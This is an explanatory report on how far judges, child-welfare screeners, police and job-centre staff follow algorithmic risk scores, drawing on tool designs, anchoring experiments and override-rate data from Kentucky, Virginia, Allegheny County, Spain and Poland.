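# Do Officials Follow Algorithmic Risk Scores? Field Evidence from Bail Courts and Child-Welfare Screening

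## Risk scores in bail courts and child-welfare hotlines

A risk score is a number that a formula calculates from official records to rank people or families by their predicted chance of a particular outcome. In the United States, bail judges see scores for the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and child-protection hotline staff see a score for the chance that a child will end up in foster care. In both settings the official makes the decision and may depart from the score. Researchers now have more than a decade of real cases to study how much the scores influence officials' decisions and whether departures from them help or hurt.

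### The bail judge and the pretrial score

Soon after police arrest someone, a judge must decide what happens to that person until trial. The judge can release the defendant outright, attach conditions, or set money bail, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. Fresno County explains in a leaflet on pretrial assessment that the Constitution makes release the norm, and that judges may impose only the least restrictive conditions that will get a defendant to return to court and obey the law.

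*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes one bail decision. In August 2018 a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, faced charges of drug possession, a gun offence and two traffic violations. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula for the kind of forecast a bail judge makes. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases. It uses nine facts about a defendant to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Most of the facts are matters of record, such as age, a pending charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supplies guides and training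 for the tool, explains the scoring in *How the PSA Works*. Each fact earns points, with four facts counting toward the failure-to-appear score, seven toward the new-arrest score and five toward the violence forecast. The totals for the first two outcomes are converted to scales from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one number and requires them to show the defendant's result on every factor.

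Kentucky's earlier tool, in force from March 2011 to July 2013, was cruder. It had twelve questions worth up to 24 points in total. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, far more than anything else. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier missed court date (2), misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate risk. If the new charge was one of the more serious felonies, he got one more point and was classed as high risk. Judges saw only the band, so totals of 6 and 13 looked the same to them.

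Neither formula includes a recommendation to the judge. Officials set those separately. Before a court starts using the PSA, local officials have to write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches combinations of scores to suggested conditions of release. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention. The *PSA Scoring App*, which calculates the scores, also applies the local matrix and prepares the report, so the scores and the suggestion can easily arrive together. In Kentucky, the legislature recommended in June 2011 that everyone in the low and moderate bands be released without money bail.

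### The hotline screener and the family score

Child-welfare hotlines take reports of suspected abuse or neglect from teachers, police officers, doctors, relatives and neighbours. Workers then screen each report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, put the national volume at four million calls a year, concerning about a tenth of American children. Agencies cannot visit all those families, and workers often have only minutes to decide.

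The best-studied hotline is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State law requires an investigation within 24 hours of any allegation of abuse or severe neglect. These allegations made up 17 per cent of reports in 2015, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Screeners and supervisors decide whether to investigate the rest, and between 2010 and 2016 they closed 52 per cent of them.

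In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version ran two statistical models on the county's linked records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and public benefits. One model estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home within two years. The other estimated the chance that a child would be reported again within two years if staff closed the report. The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of past cases, so a 20 on the placement model means the top five per cent of predicted risk.

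The screener saw one number for the whole report, the highest score that any child received on either model. In an example from *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the older of two children scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screen shows 15. If any child's placement score reached 18, the screen also showed a mandatory flag, and the screener could close the report only with a supervisor's approval (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). A high re-referral score did not trigger the flag, so two reports could both show 19 while only one had the flag.

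The county replaced this version at the end of 2018. The new one dropped the re-referral model, partly because a high score could reflect one parent calling repeatedly during a custody dispute. It also dropped public-benefits data and, for the first time, used the allegations themselves as predictors. The new model ranks a child whom a court later removed from home above one who was not removed about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

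The research group behind the Allegheny tool, led by Rhema Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology, built similar tools for counties in Colorado. In those counties, teams rather than single screeners make most of the decisions, usually on the morning after the call. In Larimer County, where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a team of about five hears the caller's account read aloud. One member, typically the supervisor, then looks up the score, which runs from 1 to 20, and the team talks until it agrees. Next to the score, the tool displays the estimated probability that the child will be removed from home, which is under 0.5 per cent for a 1, 14 per cent for a 15 and 48 per cent for a 20. The teams seem to have discussed only the score.

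Douglas County debated whether its teams should see the score before or after making a decision. Seeing it first might save time, but some staff worried that teams would screen in reports with high scores without thinking further. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the county tried both orders over four weeks. It chose to reveal the score only after the team had reached its own decision, which the team could then revise.

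### A score, a recommendation and a default

McKay, drawing on the economist Alex Albright, sorts these arrangements by how much they rely on the algorithm. They range from the official seeing no algorithmic information to a rule deciding without the official. In between, the official gets a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation, meaning an explicit suggested decision. Describing Allegheny's second version requires one more category, the default, which is a decision that takes effect unless the official gives a reason or obtains approval to depart from it. Depending on the report, that version gave officials a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, or a default.

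| What the official gets | Example | What it takes to depart |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | Allegheny, 72% of reports: a number from 1 to 20 on a bar running from green to red | Nothing, since no action is proposed |
| Recommendation | Allegheny, 4% of reports: "recommended screen out" for a score under 11 where every child is at least 12. Kentucky from June 2011: release without money bail | The official decides otherwise |
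| Default | Allegheny, 24% of reports: screened in if the score is 18 or more and a child is 16 or younger | A supervisor overrides it and writes down why |

The scale is built so that scores of 18, 19 and 20 cover 15 per cent of individual children's records. They cover 24 per cent of reports because a single high-scoring child puts the whole report in the group.

By 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS, the county had added a default to screen out low-risk reports, and screeners saw a label instead of the numerical score for both low-risk and high-risk reports. Supervisors still regularly override both defaults.

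The three forms influence officials in different ways, which affects how to interpret the evidence. A bare score can change a decision only by informing or misleading the official. A default also makes disagreement more work, even for a supervisor who thinks the score is worthless. If decisions change after an agency introduces a default, the cause may be that extra work rather than the score.

### Words for following and departing

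*Adherence* means a decision that matches the score or recommendation, whatever caused the match. When the developers of Allegheny's tool scored old reports, they found that staff had screened in 75 per cent of those the model would have flagged as mandatory, which counts as 75 per cent adherence even though staff had never seen the tool.

An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation or default. For example, a supervisor might close a flagged report because the caller described nothing that legally counts as neglect.

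*Anchoring* occurs when a number someone has already seen shifts their later judgment more than the information in it warrants. Suppose a screener sees a risk score of 19, learns that it came from a data error and so carries no information about the family, and still rates the family as more dangerous than she would have if the screen had been blank. Psychologists have produced this effect many times in laboratories, but it is much harder to establish whether it carries over to trained officials working with real files.

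*Automation bias* means following a tool despite available contrary evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an official fails to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a screener might close a report because of a low score of 3, even though the caller described bruises on a baby. In an error of commission, an official wrongly acts because of the tool's output. A screener might send investigators to a house because of a high score of 19, even though the file shows that the criminal record behind the score belongs to another man with the same name.

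*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which people give a tool's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. It often starts when they see the tool make a mistake. For example, a judge might release a defendant with a low risk score who then disappears, and ignore low scores afterward, even though most defendants who receive them return to court.

Anyone with an agency's records can count how often officials followed or overrode a risk score. Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion are harder to identify, because that requires knowing how much weight the score deserved in each case.

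### Why an override need not be a mistake

The tools predict narrow outcomes. Allegheny's current model predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years, which depends partly on the child-protection system's own decisions. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this concern in their Allegheny report and checked the scores against hospital records. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for injury, so the score reflects more than the agency's habits. But screeners must decide whether a report calls for an investigation now, which the model does not predict.

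Two training examples from Larimer County show how the risk score and the correct screening decision can differ. A child with no history in the system will tend to get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the team should screen the report out if what the caller describes does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The Larimer model does not use the current allegation. Allegheny's first version didn't either, and trainers there told staff this.

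Grimon and Mills distinguish a family's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation. A high-risk family may have been investigated last month, in which case a new visit might do more good elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues list recent investigations and limited resources among the things a screener has to weigh, and they conclude that trust differs from adherence, because a worker can believe the score and reasonably decide against it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) analyses team discussions in which caseworkers made a similar case, explaining that they departed from the scores because the algorithm relied heavily on history and lacked context.

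Judges, too, may know things that the PSA's nine factors leave out, such as the strength of the evidence or the defendant's housing or mental health. They also have to decide for themselves how a likely missed hearing compares with an unlikely act of violence, because risk scores don't weigh one against the other.

All this shows only that an override can be right. The extra information might be noise or prejudice, and the only way to find out is to look at what happened afterwards. But as McKay points out, a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. The records show when a released defendant misses court, but not when a judge has jailed someone who would have turned up.

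### Where the tools stand in 2026

Most of these tools are still in use. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, many counties elsewhere also use it, and APPR reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the county's tool as a working part of the intake office. But the re-referral model and the original mandatory flag were dropped after the first version, so studies of the tool's first two years describe a system that has since changed.

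FREOPP, a think tank that favours predictive tools, lists Northampton County in Pennsylvania, Los Angeles County and Idaho among the newer users. They do not all use the score in the same way. Los Angeles gives it to supervisors of open investigations.

In 2022, Oregon dropped its Safety at Screening tool, which, according to Oregon DHS, was modelled on Allegheny's. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny's tool in 2023, after the Associated Press raised questions about bias and transparency. The county replied that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening and that staff make the final decisions.

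Federal policy now favours wider use of such models. In March 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees child-welfare funding, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which encouraged states to adopt them. Two months later, according to StateScoop, ACF offered $6 million for pilots, including money to train staff and evaluate the results.

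## What laboratory and vignette experiments predict

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether a meaningless number could change a prison sentence. They gave experienced legal professionals a criminal case and a demand for a particular sentence, then asked what sentence they would impose. In one experiment the demand came from a source with no relevance to the case. In another, participants were told the number was random, and in a third they threw dice to produce it. Sentences moved toward the number in all three experiments. The dice experiment concerned a shoplifter and used dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 9 gave sentences of almost eight months on average, compared with a little over five months for those who threw a 3.

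A throw of the dice contains no information about a shoplifter, so all of that difference counts as anchoring. Anchoring on risk scores is harder to study because the scores do contain information, and an official who moves toward one may be learning from it.

Anchoring has held up well when researchers have repeated the experiments. Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 participants in total, in which the effect appeared again. It did not seem to depend on how much people enjoy hard thinking, whether their minds were busy with something else, or whether the researchers had warned them about it. These studies did not focus on legal decisions, but they give some reason to doubt that a warning in training would protect a judge or a screener from anchoring.

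Anchoring may be somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, according to an analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased*. Presenting a second number to counter the first reduced the effect somewhat, but the first number kept most of its influence.

### Members of the public with realistic risk scores

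Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard, ran experiments that put members of the public in the position of a bail judge reading a risk score. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen 2019), they built a pretrial tool from the records of 47,141 released felony defendants that was about as accurate as the PSA. They recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants, estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released, and earned a bonus for accurate answers. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimate.

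Both groups judged defendants from the same pool, so Green and Chen could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

Suppose people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, and the score is 50 per cent. If people who do see it answer 42 per cent on average, they have moved 12 of the 20 points, so the score's influence is 0.6. Influence averaged 0.61 across the experiment.

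That is a large effect, but it isn't necessarily anchoring, because the score deserved a lot of weight. Among defendants who kept the terms of their release, participants without the score wrongly predicted a violation 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 per cent for participants with the score and 10.1 per cent for the tool alone. The few participants who said they had followed the score completely had the most accurate predictions on average. Judged by accuracy, people gave the score too little weight, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to anchoring.

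Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. The score's influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants when it was lower than people's unaided estimates, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The gap was small in percentage points, with the score raising estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the predictions for each defendant.

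Participants rated the risk higher than the score did in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. Race did not explain these departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' records. Participants raised their predictions for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted.

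### Whether it matters when people see the score

In a second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* varied how people received the score. It had 1,156 people judge 40 defendants each. One group never saw a score, and another saw it alongside the profile. A third group found the score already filled in as their answer, which they could change. A fourth made an estimate first, then saw the score and could revise. A fifth got an explanation of the score, and a sixth got feedback on what the defendant had actually done.

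Among the participants, the group that estimated first made the best predictions. It averaged 0.782 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score with the profile. The tool alone scored 0.803. The racial gap in upward influence also shrank, from 0.38 to 0.07.

These results seem to support Douglas County's choice to reveal the score last. But even before they saw a given defendant's score, people in the group that estimated first made better estimates than people who never saw any scores (0.772 against 0.750). They had apparently learned how to judge later defendants from the scores of earlier ones. The racial gaps are also hard to compare directly, because Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own initial answer in the group that estimated first, but from the average answer of people without a score in the other groups.

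Filling in the score as the starting answer made no reliable difference to accuracy compared with just displaying it. This is weak evidence about a default like Allegheny County's, which takes far more effort to change.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, tested directly whether it matters when people see the score. Their 531 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts would be arrested again. Some saw the risk score with the profile, and others predicted first and could revise their answer after seeing the score. If people anchor on a score, those who see it at the start should end up closer to it, but the researchers found no sign of anchoring. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) later studied ways of combining human and machine predictions,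 using the answers of the participants who had predicted first.

### When people rely on a bad score

An official with good judgement would rely on a score more when it is right than when it is wrong. Green and Chen's participants did not do this in any version of the pretrial task. In three of the five groups that saw a score, participants relied on it less when it was more accurate. Their opinions about the tool's accuracy were also a poor guide to how accurate it was. When researchers have deliberately altered risk scores, participants' estimates have moved toward the altered scores.

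Feedback on each defendant's outcome led people to start giving answers near 0 or 100 per cent, probably because every outcome was a yes or no. They matched the score in 42.9 per cent of their first predictions but only about 26 per cent of later ones, and their accuracy fell to roughly that of people who had no score.

### From estimates to decisions

Estimating risk is only part of a bail judge's job. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) therefore asked some participants to estimate defendants' risk and others to decide whether to release or detain them, with or without a score. Of the 2,140 participants, 1,040 worked on bail cases and the rest on applications for home improvement loans.

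In the bail cases, seeing the score slightly lowered the average risk estimate, from 40.6 to 38.9 per cent, and the detention rate, from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent. The bigger change was that people who saw the score based their decisions more heavily on risk. For a defendant whom people considered a 30 per cent risk, this heavier weighting cut the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points, but at 60 per cent it raised the chance by 8.7 points. The gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points.

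The participants did not seem to notice this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. For the loan applications, the score cut the average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, yet participants rejected about as many applicants as they did without it.

Field evidence is harder to interpret because court records show only judges' decisions. If judges detain more high-risk defendants after a court adopts a score, they may have raised their estimates of those defendants' risk, or they may have started to care more about risk.

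### Judges, police officers and civil servants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave a fictional case to 340 American judges with criminal sentencing experience. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges became less likely to jail the affluent defendant and more likely to jail the poor one. Judges apparently interpreted risk information differently depending on the defendant's wealth, and the average effect alone could have hidden this difference.

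*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. High adherence among such officers could mean that the system had changed very few of their decisions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to defer to the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment tested whether people follow such advice selectively. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this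 tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence, although the effect had looked solid among members of the public. They did so shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more careful.

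### Predictions for real cases

Together, these experiments suggest four things that should happen when officials use risk scores at work. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Prediction | Support from experiments | Field result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions move toward the number shown | Strong for estimates of risk, weaker for decisions | Officials decide comparable cases the same way with and without a score |
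| Decisions move toward the number even when it is wrong | Strong for arbitrary sentencing numbers, and some support for altered risk scores | Officials who see an erroneous score decide as they would have with the correct one |
| A score has more influence if officials see it before forming a view | Weak: Fogliato and colleagues found no anchoring | Revealing the score later does nothing to reduce its influence |
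| Officials follow scores selectively, depending on the person's group | Mixed: present among laypeople and judges, absent among Dutch civil servants | Officials follow the same score equally often for comparable people from different groups |

Cases with a wrong score are much more informative about anchoring than cases with a correct one, because a correct score deserves some weight. If the computer displays a 19 when it should have displayed an 8, any extra concern the 19 causes is a mistake. It might not be anchoring, though, if the screener has no way to know about the error, since she could reasonably trust a tool that is usually right.

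If judges follow high scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, they may be biased, or the cases may differ in ways that the score leaves out. Vignette experiments can separate these explanations by randomly varying the defendant's race in otherwise identical cases, which researchers can't do with real defendants.

### What the experiments leave out

The most obvious thing missing from these experiments is real consequences. Answers on Mechanical Turk did not affect whether anyone went to jail, and a participant in Green and Chen's first experiment could lose at most a $2 bonus by answering badly. Half the participants finished the whole task, including the instructions and surveys, within 12 minutes, which is less than half a minute per defendant. Real officials are often rushed too, but they can be blamed for what happens after their decisions.

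The experiments also gave people little chance to improve on the score. Green and Chen's profiles listed each defendant's race, gender and the five facts the tool had used. Participants had none of the extra information that judges and screeners can use, so it is not surprising that they did worse than the tool when they departed from it.

Green and Chen's participants also saw a percentage and answered with one, which made it easy to copy the number or move partway toward it. Bail judges and screeners have to turn a score into a different kind of answer, such as an amount of money or a yes or no, so moving 61 per cent of the way toward a score has no clear equivalent in either job.

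Participants worked alone, without the colleagues and supervisors of a child-welfare hotline. They usually took part in a single session, whereas officials may use the same tool for years. People can learn from a tool within 40 cases, as the group that improved its own estimates after seeing earlier scores shows, but the results from the group that received feedback show that experience can also mislead them. Skeem and colleagues tested judges instead of laypeople, but the defendant was still fictional.

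Green and Chen defend experiments with laypeople as an inexpensive way to discover problems before a tool affects real defendants. They cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as the public, and professional experience did not keep irrelevant cues from influencing financial workers. These findings give good reason to take the experiments seriously as warnings, but much less reason to expect effects of the same size in a courtroom.

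It is also unclear whether the effects should be larger or smaller in the field. Fear of a terrible outcome might make a judge read the file more carefully, or it might make her follow the score so that nobody can blame her for ignoring it. Colleagues might notice that a score looks wrong, or the score might reassure them too. Requiring a supervisor's approval can prevent careless overrides as easily as justified ones.

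## How often officials override: agency counts

The simplest field evidence on risk scores is an agency's override rate, the share of cases in which the official did something other than what the tool recommended. Published rates range from under 1 per cent to 85 per cent. American judges, whose job Green and Chen's online participants were imitating, have some of the highest.

### American judges

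In Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge followed the 2011 recommendation of release without money bail for only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and overrode it for the rest. Some judges released more than 70 per cent of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none.

Kentucky defendants did not always stay in jail when a judge overrode the recommendation. About 67 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out before trial after the recommendation took effect, so many of those who faced money bail evidently paid it. Counting only continued detention as an override would give a rate of about one-third instead of two-thirds.

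Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, collected figures from other places. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. Garrett and Monahan cite a rate of 85 per cent for Cook County, Illinois, but it comes from a newspaper's account of a case review. They give no agreement rate for New Jersey. The state's pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018, but this doesn't show how often judges followed the recommendations, because New Jersey was also moving away from money bail.

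Virginia uses its tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, at sentencing. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommend prison or jail. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, it recommends an alternative such as probation or drug treatment; otherwise, the guideline sentence stands.

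In the 2016 fiscal year, the tool recommended an alternative for 3,396 people, and judges gave one to 1,433 of them, an override rate of 58 per cent. Judges also kept the guideline sentence for 3,079 of the 4,020 people who scored above the cut-off. Judges therefore agreed with the tool 42 per cent of the time if only low scores count as recommendations, and 61 per cent of the time if high scores count too.

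The definition of an alternative was also broad. Nearly half the people who received a recommended alternative went to a local jail for a year or less instead of to state prison. These sentences are much shorter than the typical prison term, but few people would guess that they count as following a recommendation against prison.

As in Kentucky, the statewide rate hides large differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan found that judges gave alternatives to between 7 and 85 per cent of the low-risk offenders before them. A few judges with very small caseloads could account for the extremes, but Stevenson and Doleac also found a wide range, from around 20 to almost 70 per cent.

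### Spanish police and Polish job centres

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer works through a list of questions, such as whether the man has ever used a weapon, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) explains that each level has its own protection measures. Police discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels and may guard her house at the highest.

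Officers left the risk level computed by VioGén unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites this figure as evidence that officers rely on the software instead of their own judgement. However, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note that officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. If that rule already applied when Zurita Bayona counted, the 95 per cent includes any cases in which officers thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The figure also predates the current protocol, which Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) set up.

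Eticas also misstates the figure at one point, writing that 95 per cent of *officers* chose not to change the score. The thesis counted cases, and the share of cases can be very different from the share of officers, as in Poland.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It scored 24 items, some from existing records and the rest from an interview. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most of the help on offer. The counsellor who did the interview could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report labour ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

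Staff rarely overrode the tool, but many did not think highly of it. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 per cent of job-centre staff called it useless for their everyday work. The government withdrew the tool after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds related to data protection (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

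| Tool | Decisions counted | Override rate | What an override involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail recommendation | Low- and moderate-risk defendants, median judge | 63% | A written reason, from 2013 |
| Virginia sentencing tool | Low-risk offenders, 2016 | 58% | No explanation |
| VioGén | Police risk assessments, 2014 thesis | 5% | Raising the level, since officers can't lower it |
| Polish profiling | Profiles of unemployed people | 0.58% | A typed justification, which the software logged |

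### Why agreement does not measure influence

These rates don't show that VioGén and the Polish algorithm controlled decisions, or that American judges ignored their tools.

Suppose a tool recommends release in 1,000 cases. A judge would release 800 of these defendants without the tool and releases 840 with it. Her 84 per cent agreement rate overstates the tool's influence, because she would have released 80 per cent without seeing the recommendation. If the tool never led her to detain someone she would otherwise have released, it changed 40 decisions, or 4 per cent.

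Suppose a second judge gets the same 1,000 recommendations. In 900 of the cases she ignores the tool and releases 320 people, as she would have without it. The other 100 defendants are homeless. She would normally release only 10 of them, but because their scores are low she releases 90. She releases 410 people in total, so she overrides the tool 59 per cent of the time. Yet the tool has changed 80 of her decisions, twice as many as for the first judge, and all 80 involve homeless defendants.

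| | Released without the tool | Released with the tool | Agreement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 800 | 840 | 84% | 4% |
| Second judge | 330 | 410 | 41% | 8% |

Court records would show the 840 and 410 people the judges released, but not the 800 and 330 they would have released without the tool. Nobody can work out the tool's influence without both sets of numbers. To learn whether the Kentucky and Virginia tools changed decisions, researchers have to compare cases judges decided with the tools to similar cases decided without them.

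The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how VioGén rated a Madrid woman, Lobna Hemid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. An override count would record this case as agreement whether the officer deferred to the software or independently thought she was safe.

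A change to VioGén's formula gives a better hint of its influence than the 95 per cent acceptance rate does. AlgorithmWatch quotes Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, as saying that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after a new version came into use in March 2019. If officers kept accepting nearly every result, the new formula changed the protection that many women received while the override rate stayed about the same. That would be strong evidence that the formula affects decisions, but not evidence of anchoring, since the new version may have been better at spotting danger.

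An override rate, whether low or high, doesn't show whether officials anchor on scores, because it doesn't compare their decisions with the ones they would have made without the scores. Kentucky's judges could have rejected most recommendations and still have set lower bail than they would have without the score.

### What raises or lowers the count

The override rate depends heavily on how far the recommendations are from what officials already do. Kentucky and Virginia adopted their tools to reduce the number of people in jail or prison, and Virginia's legislature set a target of diverting the lowest-risk 25 per cent of drug and property offenders who would otherwise be incarcerated. Recommendations meant to change judges' habits will conflict with them, so a high override rate partly reflects how much change the legislature wanted.

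If a tool recommends what officials already do, they will usually agree with it, but it won't change their decisions. In Allegheny County, staff decisions matched most of the tool's mandatory flags before staff had seen the tool. Garrett and Monahan describe a similar possibility in Pennsylvania, where the parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2013. The criminologist Richard Berk found that the board released roughly the same proportions of prisoners with or without the forecasts. Its members may have ignored the forecasts, or they may already have been relying on much of the same information.

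Rules about whether officials must explain their decisions also matter. Virginia judges can reject a recommended alternative sentence without giving a reason, and six in ten of the judges Garrett and Monahan surveyed thought that requiring written reasons would lead to more alternative sentences. Kentucky's Supreme Court introduced such a requirement for money bail in 2013, but some judges satisfied it by writing only "flight risk" or "danger".

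Poland's rule was formally similar but probably harder to ignore. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so even a short explanation took up a noticeable part of the time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think the justification requirement helps explain why overrides were so rare. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, also found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the algorithm. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, face elections, and Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime.

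Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides can reduce the number recorded even when workers disagree with the tool just as often. Some workers won't bother to ask, and others will be refused. In both cases, the recorded decision will match the tool's recommendation.

Officials who enter the data can also get around a tool without overriding it. Polish counsellors had to choose from 22 answers to record what made it hard for each unemployed person to find work, and these answers fed into the score. Homelessness was not on the list, so for a homeless client one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a different answer if it was personal hygiene. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted, while others treated the computer's answer as final. *When a Human Says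 "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

Spanish officers fill in the VioGén form themselves, so an officer worried about a woman could choose the higher-risk answer when in doubt. A Kentucky judge receives a finished risk band and can express disagreement only by departing from the recommendation. This difference could explain part of the gap between the American and European override rates.

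Sometimes an official accepts the score but can't act on it. Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges used alternatives to jail more often in districts with more mental health and drug treatment. A judge may agree that a defendant is low risk but choose prison because there is no treatment programme to send him to, and that decision is recorded as an override.

Finally, some decisions have no recorded recommendation. Virginia's sentencing commission had no risk form for 1,027 of its 8,443 eligible offenders in 2016, and 408 of these people received an alternative sentence. If all 408 were low risk and the other 619 were not, judges followed 48 per cent of recommendations for an alternative. If the 619 were low risk and the 408 were not, judges followed 36 per cent. The reported figure is 42 per cent, but the missing cases may not resemble the rest. Prosecutors prepared the paperwork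 in 83 per cent of the missing cases, compared with 53 per cent of cases with a form, and 62 per cent of the missing cases involved a written plea agreement, compared with 39 per cent of cases with a form. In many of the missing cases, the lawyers may have settled on a sentence before the judge saw the file, with or without looking at the risk score.

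## Natural experiments with bail judges

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the state's risk assessment when setting bail. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant in the low and moderate bands. Because the rules changed statewide on one day, researchers could compare judges' decisions before and after the change, which they couldn't do by only counting how often judges overrode recommendations. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changes what officials see without researchers arranging it.

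### Kentucky before and after the reform

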